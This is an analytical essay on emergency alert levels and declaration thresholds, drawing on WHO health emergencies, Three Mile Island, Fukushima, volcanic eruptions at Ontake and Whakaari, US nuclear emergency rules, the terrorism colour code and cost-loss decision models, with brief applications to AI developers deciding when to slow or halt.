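A separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, would add further consequences to a pandemic emergency. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produced, at least half of it as donations. In February 2026 countries were still negotiating the annex that sets out this arrangement, and they could not sign the treaty until they had adopted the annex.

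A higher level would not have helped in 2014, when WHO was late in using the level it had. It would have been a better remedy for the failure of February 2020, because WHO could have followed its January declaration with a stronger one, though it is less clear when WHO would have done so. On 30 January 2020 the Director-General could have argued that all four conditions were met or likely to be met soon, but a committee that had just split over the lower level would probably have hesitated over the higher one. If WHO had waited until March, the new level would only have given legal standing to the word "pandemic".

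Adding a higher level could still lead to earlier PHEIC declarations. Health Policy Watch now calls a PHEIC WHO's second-highest level of alert, and a Director-General may find it easier to declare one now that it is no longer the most drastic option. The risk is that governments will treat a PHEIC as a preliminary warning and wait for the higher level before they act.

### The first test

WHO first had to choose between the two levels in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus was spreading in the DRC. The virus causes a form of Ebola disease that had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province by 16 May. Two travellers from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other, had also tested positive in Uganda's capital.

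Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May and ruled out a pandemic emergency in the same statement. WHO (2026) notes that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an emergency committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with both decisions.

| Emergency | PHEIC declared | Deaths reported by then | International spread by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | Nearly 1,000 | Explosive spread in three countries |
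| Ebola, DRC | 17 July 2019 | More than 1,600 | Cases in Uganda the month before |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 170 | Fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | 80 suspected | Two confirmed cases in Uganda |

The declaration came much earlier than in the previous two Ebola emergencies, and Tedros had also been in charge in 2019. The new top level may have made the decision easier, but there are other explanations. He had seen the criticism of the earlier delays, both affected governments cooperated, and the lack of a vaccine made waiting more dangerous. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

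The declaration was early relative to the number of known deaths, but not relative to the spread of the virus. Tedros said the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and a new alert level cannot help until someone detects the outbreak.

The epidemic then grew to 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 most recent deaths, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still getting care too late or not at all. WHO considers the worsening insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. When the committee met for the second time, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had started with two known cases and had postponed a festival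 that can draw two million people. An early alarm may be most useful to countries that still have few cases and can act on it, though Uganda might have done the same without one.

WHO also advised countries outside the region not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and make it harder to get help to the affected area. A country that responded to the declaration by stopping all traffic could have made the outbreak worse.

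On 18 November Tedros confirmed that the epidemic was still a PHEIC. The level was the same as in May, although confirmed cases had risen more than a thousandfold, because WHO's scale reflects the danger to other countries more than the suffering in one. As with New Zealand's volcano bulletins, people who followed only the official level would have missed changes that WHO reported elsewhere. The organization raised its separate risk rating for the DRC from "high" to "very high" within days of the declaration, while keeping the global rating at "low". On 27 November it also updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

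## Accidents and eruptions that moved faster than the levels

Health officials usually have days or weeks to argue over whether to declare an emergency. In a reactor accident people may have hours, and before a steam explosion at a volcano they may have minutes. A level can protect people from such dangers only if it meets a timing condition:

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

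Lead time is the time from the trigger to the harm. Response time is the sum of the time spent detecting, deciding and acting. Detecting includes working out what a reading means, since an alarm is little use to staff who misunderstand it. Deciding ends with a declaration or an order, and acting ends when people are safe or the process has stopped. The same sum would apply to an AI developer deciding when to halt a training run.

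### Three Mile Island: a leak that the crew misread

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, reprinted by Three Mile Island Alert, is a presidential commission's almost minute-by-minute account of the 1979 accident. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March. An emergency shutdown ended the chain reaction eight seconds later, but material in the fuel still gave off about 6% as much heat as before.

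A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Pumps stop and the reactor scrams |
| 4:02 | Emergency pumps start automatically; operators cut their flow a few minutes later |
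| 4:11 | An alarm signals high water in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | Operators turn off all four main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| About 6:00 | Signs appear that some of the fuel's metal cladding has burst |
| 6:22 | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| 6:48 | As much as two thirds of the core may be above the water |
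| Shortly before 7:00 | Staff declare a site emergency |
| 7:24 | The station manager declares a general emergency |
| 7:45 | The NRC's regional office opens and learns of the accident |

The commission called the sump alarm "a clear indication of a leak or break in the system", so it is a reasonable trigger to measure from. The first signs of burst cladding came about 109 minutes later. The operators closed the backup valve 131 minutes after the alarm, about 22 minutes too late. They spent nearly all of that time working out what was wrong, and closing the valve was quick once somebody thought of it.

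The crew had plenty of information. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. A gauge showed water rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls coolant pressure. The operators thought this meant the reactor had enough water, but steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they reduced the flow from the emergency pumps.

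The temperature of the valve's drain pipe should also have alerted them. One procedure called for closing the backup valve at 130°F, and another listed 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, so the crew dismissed a reading that the shift supervisor remembered as about 230°F. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Staff can no longer use a limit as a trigger once they are used to readings above it in normal operation.

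The plant's emergency plan also relied on a sign that came late. It called for a site emergency when an event threatened "an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to the immediate environment", but radiation readings rose sharply only after 6 a.m., when the fuel was already failing. Under current US rules, staff could declare an Alert over the loss of coolant, although they would still have to recognise that coolant was being lost.

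Staff moved up to the next level much faster. At 7:20 a lead-shielded monitor high in the containment building read 8 rem per hour, which staff took to mean about 800 rem per hour in the building itself. The reading was unmistakable, and the station manager declared a general emergency about four minutes later.

The half hour between the two declarations was too short to warn everyone. State and county officials heard about the site emergency, but the company's call to the NRC reached an answering service, which tried two officials at home when both were on their way to work. The NRC learned of the accident about 20 minutes after the plant had declared its highest emergency level, so the lower level gave the agency no warning.

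An earlier declaration might have brought in someone who could see the problem. Shortly after 6 a.m., an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call whether the backup valve was shut. The commission could not establish whether his question led the crew to close it, because an operator gave other explanations. But a senior technical manager who had arrived at 4:45 a.m. was as puzzled as the crew, so calling in more people would have improved the odds of finding the problem but not guaranteed it. According to the NRC's copy of the commission's report, plant managers and officials remained unsure for four days how serious the accident was.

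### Ontake: seven minutes of clear warning

Many climbers were on Mount Ontake in central Japan when it erupted on 27 September 2014. The alert level was 1, the lowest of five. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, according to The Watchers' *Increased seismicity at Mount Ontake, Alert Level raised, Japan* (2022).

A possible warning came about two weeks earlier, on 10 and 11 September, when the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) recorded more earthquakes per day than at any time since Ontake's previous eruption, in 2007. *The Phreatic Eruption of Mt. Ontake Volcano in 2014* (Yamaoka, 2017) explains that the agency left the level unchanged because it found no swelling of the ground, no volcanic tremor (a continuous shaking that often accompanies moving fluids), and far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than in 2007. The earthquakes then became less frequent.

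The clear signal came on the day of the eruption, when the ground near the summit started to tilt at 11:45:10 a.m. The volcano erupted at 11:52, according to *Shallow pressure sources associated with the 2007 and 2014 phreatic eruptions*. In the ten minutes before the eruption, small earthquakes also moved towards the surface and tremor grew stronger.

An episode at Ontake in 2022 gives an idea of how long the agency needs to decide. Earthquakes increased from 2:15 p.m. on 23 February, and instruments picked up tremor and uplift four minutes later, according to the website VolcanoDiscovery. The agency raised the level to 2 at 4:35 p.m., two hours and 20 minutes after the increase began. No eruption followed, and the unrest died down in March.

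If climbers near the crater in 2014 had needed 20 minutes to get clear, and the decision had been as slow as the one in 2022, the response would have taken 160 minutes. The lead time was just under seven minutes. The agency might well have decided faster in a more obvious emergency, but even with an instant decision, the climbers would have been 13 minutes short.

A different response could have fit into the time available. If a siren had sounded automatically after one minute of unusual tilting, and climbers could have reached a strong shelter in three more minutes, the response would have taken four minutes. Such a system would need shelters close to where people walk, and the siren would sometimes sound when no eruption followed.

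The September earthquakes gave much more warning, but it is hard to say that they should have triggered a closure. The agency had only the earthquakes to go on in September 2014, without the tremor and uplift it also had in 2022. A rule based on earthquakes alone would have kept people away from the crater, but it would also close the summit during many harmless episodes.

This choice is especially difficult with steam-driven eruptions. Discover's *Over 30 Hikers Die During Ontake Eruption in Japan* points out that earthquakes and tremor come mainly from moving magma, so the usual monitoring methods often fail. At Shindake, another Japanese crater, the ground also began to tilt only shortly before a 2014 eruption.

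### Whakaari: three weeks at a raised level

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a privately owned volcano about 50 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand. Some years before the 2019 eruption, tourists and tour staff made about 25,000 visits a year. GNS Science raised the alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November 2019, but tours continued. When the volcano erupted on 9 December, 47 people were on the island, and 22 of them died.

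Scientists had already detected the activity and made their decision when the 21-day lead time began. Even if a tour company had needed a day to cancel its trips, it would have had 20 days to spare. But New Zealand's alert levels describe volcanic activity and don't require anyone to stay away, so there is no limit to how long a response can take.

Waiting for the next level was also risky because level 2 is the highest level for unrest. A company that planned to stop its tours at level 3 would have stopped them after the eruption had started.

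Tour companies could argue that level 2 was not a forecast and that a restless volcano might stay there for months without erupting. At 25,000 visits a year, closing the island for those three weeks would have meant about 1,400 fewer visits. That would have been a small loss in 2019, but several long closures with no eruption would have prevented many more visits, and companies might have pressed for a higher threshold.

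Someone also needs the authority to close access to a volcano. Fearnley, Winson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Volcano Crisis Communication* that volcanologists rarely have it. After two small steam-driven eruptions in 2012 at Te Maari, on New Zealand's Mount Tongariro, the Department of Conservation closed a popular walking track in the national park it manages.

The authority to order an evacuation doesn't protect people if officials don't use it. In 1985 an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed more than 23,000 people, most of them in mudflows. Fearnley and colleagues write that scientists had issued an alert in time, but local authorities and communities did not act on it. People in the town of Armero had apparently misunderstood terms used in public education campaigns about the danger. A binding duty to evacuate might have made officials act, but residents would still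 have needed to understand why they should leave.

### Three ways to run out of time

The timing condition makes it easier to see where each response broke down.

| | Three Mile Island | Ontake | Whakaari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sump alarm | Ground starts to tilt | Level raised to 2 |
| Harm | First burst cladding | Eruption | Eruption |
| Lead time | About 109 minutes | Just under 7 minutes | 21 days |
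| Time to detect | Most of 131 minutes | 1 minute (assumed) | Already complete |
| Time to decide | Minutes | 140 minutes, as in 2022 | Already complete |
| Time to act | Minutes | 20 minutes (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Enough time? | Yes, but the crew misread the signs | No | Yes, but nobody had to act |

The clear signal came too late at Ontake. It came early enough at Three Mile Island, but the crew did not understand it. At Whakaari, the scientists understood the signal and raised the level, but no binding action followed.

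A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent another. More alarms would probably not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, who already had too many. A ban on visits at level 2 could have saved everyone on Whakaari, but Japan's level 2 instruction to stay away from the crater did not protect people at Ontake, because the volcano was still at level 1 when it erupted.

People can disagree about how to classify a case. Someone who thinks the September earthquakes at Ontake were a sufficient warning would say that the agency misread them. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. To test it fairly, researchers would have to count how often similar earthquakes at similar volcanoes passed without an eruption.

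### What the remedies cost

Skipping levels shortens the time to decide. Suppose staff need 10 minutes to detect a danger, 30 minutes to approve each of three levels and two hours to evacuate an area. Going through the levels one at a time would take three hours and 40 minutes, while going straight to the top level would take two hours and 40 minutes. If the harm is three hours away, only going straight to the top would complete the evacuation in time. This is one reason US nuclear plants declare the highest class that any condition requires.

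But skipping a level also skips the preparation that would have happened there. If drivers and buses are not yet in place, the evacuation in this example might take 30 minutes longer, which would use up half the time saved and miss the deadline by 10 minutes. A scheme that allows skipping therefore has to keep some people and equipment ready even when nothing seems wrong. Skipping also can't make up for a late signal. *Ontake Erupts, Shows Difficulty of Predicting Volcanic Disaster* reports that the Japanese agency went straight from level 1 to level 3, "Do not approach the volcano", but only after the eruption.

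When the highest level triggers action automatically, nobody has to decide. This suits dangers that develop faster than people can confer, such as the 2010 flash crash. However, a faulty instrument or a misleading measurement can then set off the most drastic response with nobody to stop it.

Allowing people to intervene brings back the risk that they will misread the situation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps started automatically two minutes into the accident and sent in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if they had left the pumps running. Designers could make such a system harder to override, for example by requiring a second, independent reading before anyone can do so. That would protect against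 the operators' mistake, but it would also slow operators who had a good reason to intervene.

The Whakaari eruption suggests starting protective action at a lower level, when there is more time. Fearnley and colleagues report that daily use of a warning system at Pinatubo, in the Philippines, prompted evacuations that saved tens of thousands of lives in 1991. But people may also evacuate for an eruption that never comes. In 1976, steam-driven explosions on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe led to mass evacuations and a public argument among scientists, but the large eruption some of them feared did not happen.

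Keeping tourists off an island for a few weeks costs much less than moving a city, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence. Scheme designers can therefore attach inexpensive protections to the lower levels and keep evacuations for the higher ones. They also have to watch for a side effect of tying actions to levels. Volcano observatory staff say they may hesitate to raise a level if doing so triggers costly measures.

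Permanent restrictions are the main option left where no warning would arrive in time, because they don't need a trigger. If an unpredictable eruption is equally likely at any moment and the risk to each person near the crater stays the same, halving the average number of people there halves the expected number of deaths. Operators could do this by admitting fewer visitors or making each visit shorter.

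A permanent ban would save more lives, but at Whakaari it would prevent 25,000 visits a year, including in years without a deadly eruption. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the volcano erupts without warning and how much risk visitors knowingly accept. Shelters and limits on visitor numbers would allow some visits to continue but leave some of the danger.

### Whether a fast hazard needs a single stop

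A danger that moves too fast for several emergency levels may seem to call for a single stop. A reactor scram is the best example, because requiring staff to declare an Alert first would only delay the shutdown.

Nobody can switch off a volcano, so officials can only move people away or protect them where they are. That takes as long under a single threshold as under graduated levels. At Ontake, a single rule to clear the summit when the ground began to tilt would still have given climbers less than seven minutes. At Whakaari, a single rule to end tours once an eruption began would have failed completely, but a ban on tours at an intermediate level could have worked.

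A fast crisis doesn't rule out a graduated response either. The 2010 eruption of Merapi, in Indonesia, quickly became a major crisis, and Fearnley and colleagues credit preparedness and practice with saving thousands of people. Their brief account doesn't separate the effect of the alert levels from that of the training, so it is limited evidence for the levels themselves. But it shows that people can respond quickly to a fast-moving danger if they have planned what to do.

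Rapid escalation is a good reason to choose an early trigger and automate the response. It justifies removing an intermediate level only if that level delays the stop or passes too quickly for anyone to use it. A level that only calls in extra staff can run alongside an automatic stop without slowing it down.

A stop may also leave part of the danger in place. After the scram at Three Mile Island, the crew still had to find the leak, restore the flow of water and bring in help.

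## Who declares a level, how long it lasts and why people hesitate

An early trigger helps little if the person who must act on it is out of reach, lacks the authority or is reluctant to use it. In some schemes, a reading puts the level into force automatically. In others, one named person on site declares it, or the head of an agency or government does so from a distance.

| Arrangement | Example | Time from trigger to declaration |
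|---|---|---|
| Automatic entry | US market-wide trading halt | Almost none |
| One named person on site | Emergency director at a US nuclear plant | Up to 15 minutes |
| Head of government | Japan's prime minister, Fukushima, 2011 | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Head of an agency, advised by a committee | WHO, COVID-19, 2020 | About eight days |

The differences depend partly on how hard the decision is. A share index is a single number, while WHO's committee had to judge how far a new disease might spread. But some of the delay comes from passing information upwards and waiting for busy people, and would shrink if someone closer to the danger could decide. An observatory's scientists usually set volcano levels, as Fearnley and Beaven note, though some countries divide the task differently.

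### One person and two 15-minute limits

At a US nuclear plant, the senior person on shift usually acts as emergency director until a manager arrives to take over. The director doesn't need permission from company headquarters to declare an emergency class. Under the criteria that the NRC and FEMA issued in 1980, the director may not delegate the decision to notify outside authorities or to recommend measures to protect the public, though a colleague can make the call to the authorities.

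Much of the argument over when to declare a level takes place before any emergency. NRC rules require each plant to agree on its first set of EALs with state and local governments and to review the EALs with them every year. Officials who receive a declaration should therefore already know the conditions behind it.

Under the rules, a plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of when operators have information showing that an EAL has been exceeded. It must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. The first 15 minutes start when the information is available, even if nobody has understood it yet.

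Some EALs depend on an analysis, such as a laboratory test of the coolant. NEI explains that the time limit for declaring an emergency under these EALs starts when staff have the result, so a slow laboratory could delay a declaration without breaking the limit. The NRC expects plants to keep people on shift who can finish such analyses in a reasonable time.

Other EALs require a condition to last for a set period, and staff have to use that period to prepare the classification. If a plant loses power at 2:00 and the EAL requires a 15-minute loss, staff should be ready to declare at 2:15.

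The NRC requires plants to have the capability to meet the first limit, which is slightly weaker than requiring them to meet it every time. The agency chose this wording so that a crew could finish an urgent task that protects the public, such as restoring cooling, before completing the paperwork (NRC, 2011). The delay must not deprive local officials of the chance to act, and it must have a cause that the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

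After the plant calls, state or local officials decide what to do next. If the danger is urgent, the warning system should reach people within about 15 minutes of that call. If a plant exceeds an EAL for a General Emergency at 2:00 and everyone uses all the time available, the director declares the emergency at 2:15, the plant notifies the state at 2:30 and residents receive the warning at 2:45.

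NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) traces the notification limit to a 1975 study of reactor accidents, which assumed that a release could begin as little as 30 minutes after an accident started. In such an accident, radioactive material could start to escape at 2:30, 15 minutes before residents heard about it. The limits are therefore short enough only if people treat them as maximums and usually finish sooner.

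More recent studies suggest that severe accidents develop more slowly and would leave more than 30 minutes. One commenter told the NRC that extra time might lead to better decisions about the public, since evacuations also do harm. The NRC agreed to reconsider the timing. It also said that plants normally choose their recommendations to the public within the 15 minutes for notification, but that no regulation requires this. On its *Nuclear Facility Response* page, however, the NRC says that plants "must" do so.

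Both limits were still in force in late August 2026. Sources differ on when to expect the final version of the NRC's July proposal on licensing and emergency planning. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gives December, while Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's own schedule, gives 26 February 2027.

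### How often US plants declared late

Before 2011, classifying an emergency within 15 minutes was only a goal. In 1985, after two serious delays, the NRC warned plants about slow declarations, and in 1995 it set out the goal in guidance to its own staff. The industry then tracked its performance voluntarily. Plant staff did well in drills, but between 2000 and 2009 the NRC found 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all.

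All 13 failures involved the two lowest classes, and none required protection for the public. If the 32 declarations in 2013 were typical, there would have been about 320 in a decade, so roughly 4% went wrong, counting only the failures the NRC found. The NRC suggested that the lack of a binding time limit might have been one cause, and it worried that the same weakness could appear in a more serious accident.

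The new limit did not cover small research reactors, because the NRC wanted more analysis first. It did, however, give an example of the problems a late declaration can cause. In 2008, a tornado damaged a building that housed such a reactor, and the NRC could have sent help earlier, and with better information, if it had known sooner.

### Fukushima, 11 March 2011

Japanese law gave the decision to the prime minister. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had to report certain failures to the government. If the industry minister judged that they amounted to an emergency, he had to tell the prime minister, who then had to declare one immediately.

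| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 p.m. | Earthquake; the three running reactors shut down automatically |
| About 3:37 p.m. | The tsunami floods the plant, which soon loses almost all power |
| 3:42 p.m. | TEPCO reports the loss of AC power |
| 4:45 p.m. | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm whether water is reaching reactors 1 and 2, a condition for declaring an emergency |
| 5:42 p.m. | Industry minister Banri Kaieda asks Prime Minister Naoto Kan to approve a declaration |
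| 6:12 p.m. | Kan leaves for a meeting with other party leaders |
| 7:03 p.m. | Kan declares a nuclear emergency |
| 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima prefecture tells people within 2 kilometres to leave |
| 9:23 p.m. | Kan orders evacuation within 3 kilometres and tells people between 3 and 10 kilometres to stay indoors |

TEPCO's second report took 57 minutes to reach Kan as a request for a declaration, and he took another 81 minutes to issue one. Government and parliamentary inquiries both described how he questioned Kaieda and other officials about the state of the reactors and the legal basis for a declaration, then broke off to meet the party leaders. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the people around the prime minister had not grasped how much of the response depended on the declaration.

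His questions were reasonable for a politician who had never used the law before. Staff at a US plant settle those questions years ahead, when they agree on EALs. Under NEI's present guide, a plant should declare a General Emergency after 15 minutes without AC power and vital DC power, so an emergency director on site could have declared one at about 4 p.m., three hours before Kan did. The comparison somewhat favors the US arrangement, because NEI published that guide after the accident.

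The delay probably had little effect on how much radiation people received, since the first explosion did not happen until the following afternoon, but it did postpone the evacuation orders. The declaration also did not inform people by itself. In the parliamentary inquiry's survey of evacuated residents, which drew more than 10,000 replies, only about a fifth of respondents from the plant's host towns said they knew of the accident when Kan ordered the first evacuation. They were recalling a chaotic night months later, so the exact share is uncertain, but memory errors are unlikely to explain such a low share.

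### Why people hesitate

Cost is the most obvious reason to wait. It was one reason WHO delayed its Ebola declaration in 2014, and volcano scientists know that a higher alert colour can send airlines on longer routes. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because US nuclear plants sometimes declared an Unusual Event late even though doing so costs very little.

Hope of a quick repair may explain some of those cases. An operator who expects to restart a pump in ten minutes has a reason not to alarm the county first. The NRC's 1995 guidance, its 2011 rule and NEI's guide all say that the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for fixing the problem. The repeated warning suggests that regulators thought operators would be tempted to delay a declaration while they tried a repair, though it doesn't show how often any did.

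NEI's guide allows for fast repairs. Suppose an automatic shutdown fails and the backup pumps that should cool the reactor do not start. If an operator starts them by hand before the director has finished the declaration, staff classify only the failed shutdown. This avoids declaring a serious emergency, and perhaps moving people, over a condition that no longer exists. The director must not slow down to give the operator time, but an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a director was being careful or was hoping for a repair.

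A brief event that meets an EAL, such as an earthquake, still requires a declaration after it ends. If staff discover only after an event is over that they missed it, they report it to the NRC within an hour of the discovery instead of declaring an emergency. This makes the plant disclose the event without starting an emergency response that is no longer needed.

Officials also fear causing panic. In 1985 the UN's disaster relief office advised governments to prepare public announcements before a volcanic crisis to limit panic, according to Fearnley and Beaven. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to Kan, said in May 2011 that officials had held back forecasts of where the radiation would spread partly because they feared panic. This is direct evidence that the fear led them to withhold information, but not that it delayed the declaration. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass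 panic is rare, so officials probably give this fear too much weight.

There is better evidence that people hesitate because they fear blame for a false alarm. Some of the US volcano scientists Fearnley interviewed preferred to wait for this reason. Interviews can show that people worry about this, but not how many hours or days the worry adds. Either way, the incentive favors waiting, because everyone knows who raised a false alarm, while nobody asks why a scientist waited a day if nothing happened.

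Declaring a level can also sound like an admission of failure. TEPCO's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. Within days of the 2011 Fukushima accident, the company estimated damage far above that at reactor 1, but it avoided the word "meltdown" until May. In 2016 a panel commissioned by TEPCO found that its president at the time had told staff not to use it. A more precise definition would not have helped, because managers held back the label over how it would sound.

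Practice can also make people hesitate. By 2011 the NRC had noticed that nearly all the large exercises at US plants followed the same script. The emergency rose through the four classes in order, staff were not allowed to stop the accident in time, and the radioactive release began after the General Emergency was declared and ended before the exercise did. Someone who has only ever practised an Alert before a Site Area Emergency may look for the Alert first in a real accident, even though the rules allow skipping levels. The NRC changed its requirements so that exercises would vary more, with some involving little or no release.

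A time limit helps when people delay out of hope or indecision, and EALs agreed in advance let a director point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement. Neither helps much when declaring a level would embarrass the organisation, because the people who would be embarrassed also control the information. An outside body that sees the same data could declare the level instead, but it would need time to understand the data. A government deciding who should declare a level of AI risk would face the same trade-off, because the developer would know more than an outside body but may have an interest in not declaring.

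### The US terrorism colour code

Hesitation can also keep a level too high. In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism and initially set it at yellow. The levels were green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe.

Officials raised the whole country to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and returned it to yellow within about a month each time. After that they raised the level only for parts of the economy. They put financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington on orange in 2004, and public transport in 2005. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, they put flights from Britain to the US on red for a few days and other flights on orange. Aviation then stayed on orange until the scheme ended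 in 2011.

The country never reached blue or green, the two lowest of the five levels. Yellow meant a "significant" risk of attack, so an official could go lower only by announcing that the risk was no longer significant. An attack the following week would have ended that official's career, while staying at yellow carried no such danger. Officials also had no instrument that could show the threat had passed. With the two lowest levels unused, most people could learn from the scale only whether the government was more worried than usual.

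Officials also disagreed about raising the level. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, said after leaving office that his department had often been the least willing to raise it and that others in the administration had sometimes overruled him. This is only his side of the story, but it suggests that a group can push the level up, rather than delay, when each member fears blame for a missed attack.

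A task force that reviewed the scheme in 2009 found that the colours worked better for police forces and other institutions than for the public, who had lost confidence in them. Its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but they wanted more specific warnings and a normal level that the government would return to unless it could justify a higher one.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert expires on a set date unless the department extends it. No level stays in force between alerts, so nobody has to lower one and declare the country safe.

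The new alerts were also hard to use, and the department issued none in the following twelve years. In 2015 it added a less formal bulletin for general trends, which also had an end date. From January 2021 to November 2023 it issued one bulletin after another almost without a break.

### What a sunset date can and cannot do

A level with a sunset date ends unless someone takes responsibility for keeping it, so it doesn't continue just because nobody has taken responsibility for lowering it. Sunset dates are useful when the danger has no clear end, as with terrorism, and when the restrictions are burdensome enough that people should have to justify them again.

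But renewal can become routine. A national emergency in the US lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months, but the polio emergency it declared in May 2014 was still in force eleven years later, after more than 40 committee meetings. Polio was still spreading, so the renewals may all have been right, and the deadline at least made the committee review the evidence and publish its reasons.

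The opposite risk is that a justified response ends because of a missed meeting, a political dispute or fatigue. Suppose a danger lasts a year and the response to it expires every three months unless renewed. It would need renewal after three, six and nine months. If each renewal has a 90% chance of going through, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the response would end too early in about 27% of such cases. A six-month period would need only one renewal and reduce that risk to 10%, but an unnecessary response could last up to six months before anyone had to defend it.

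WHO limits this risk by having its recommendations expire while the emergency itself stays in force until the Director-General ends it. If the emergency declared over Bundibugyo virus in May 2026 had expired automatically after three months, it would have ended in August, although WHO still considered the epidemic an emergency in November.

Nuclear plants have little need for sunset dates, because staff can check whether the condition behind a declaration still exists. NEI advises plants to lower or end an Alert once the condition that caused it has gone and the plant's other requirements are met. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with lasting damage, they should end the emergency and begin a separate recovery phase rather than step down through the lower classes, because a plant with a damaged core is in a different position from one that has just reached an Alert.

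A condition for ending a level is better than an end date when people can measure the danger and agree on the result. When they can't, a date can prompt a review without ending every measure at once. For example, burdensome restrictions might lapse unless someone renews them, while monitoring and reporting continue until someone stops them. Who renews a restriction also matters, because an official who imposed it may be reluctant to admit that it is no longer needed, while someone whose budget or sales depend on lifting it is biased toward doing so.

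## Choosing several thresholds when the signal is noisy

Whoever declares or renews a level has to decide how much evidence is enough. Weather forecasters have had a simple rule for this since the 1950s, the cost-loss model. Suppose a frost would destroy fruit worth £1,000, and heating the orchard costs £100 and saves all of it. If the grower doesn't heat, her expected loss is the probability of frost times £1,000. That passes £100 when the probability passes 10%, so she should light the heaters then. With C for the cost of protection, L for the loss it avoids and p for the probability of harm, she should protect when

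p > C/L

Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the same one-to-ten ratio to explain the rule to users of weather forecasts. When the forecast chance of frost is just above 10%, about nine in ten heated nights are frost-free. The grower still saves money over many nights, because a frost costs ten times as much as the heating. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low.

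Forecasts are worth most to a user whose ratio of cost to loss equals the usual frequency of the event, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. If frost came on 10% of nights, the grower would have no obvious policy without a forecast. If it came on one night in a thousand, she could leave the heaters off all year and lose little.

### When a middle level is worth having

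Most real responses remove only part of the danger, and there are often more than two to choose from. Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, published a generalised cost-loss model in 1985 that allows for more than two actions. For ordered responses, let C(i) be the cost of response i and L(i) the loss that would still occur if the danger came. The expected cost of response i is C(i) + p × L(i). It becomes cheaper than the response below it when

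p > [C(i) − C(i−1)] / [L(i−1) − L(i)]

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of the stronger response, and the bottom is the extra loss it avoids.

In an invented example, an AI developer can carry on, slow down or halt. Any unit of cost will do.

| Response | Cost | Loss if the danger comes | Expected cost at 5% | At 12% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 120 | 200 |
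| Slowdown | 10 | 600 | 40 | 82 | 130 |
| Halt | 100 | 50 | 102.5 | 106 | 110 |

The slowdown becomes the best choice at 10/400, or 2.5%, and the halt at 90/550, or 16.4%. If the developer could only halt or carry on, it should halt at 100/950, or 10.5%.

If the slowdown barely works and leaves a loss of 950, it beats no action only at probabilities above 10/50, or 20%, but the halt beats the slowdown above 90/900, or 10%. The slowdown is therefore never the best choice. At a probability of 5%, its expected loss is 57.5, compared with 50 for no action. At 12%, its expected loss is 124, compared with 106 for the halt.

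A middle level is worth having only if the switching points rise from one level to the next. The slowdown is better than no action above the first switching point and better than the halt below the second, so it is the best choice only between the two. Here the slowdown costs a tenth as much as the halt, so it must avoid more than a tenth as much loss, which means more than 95 compared with the halt's 950.

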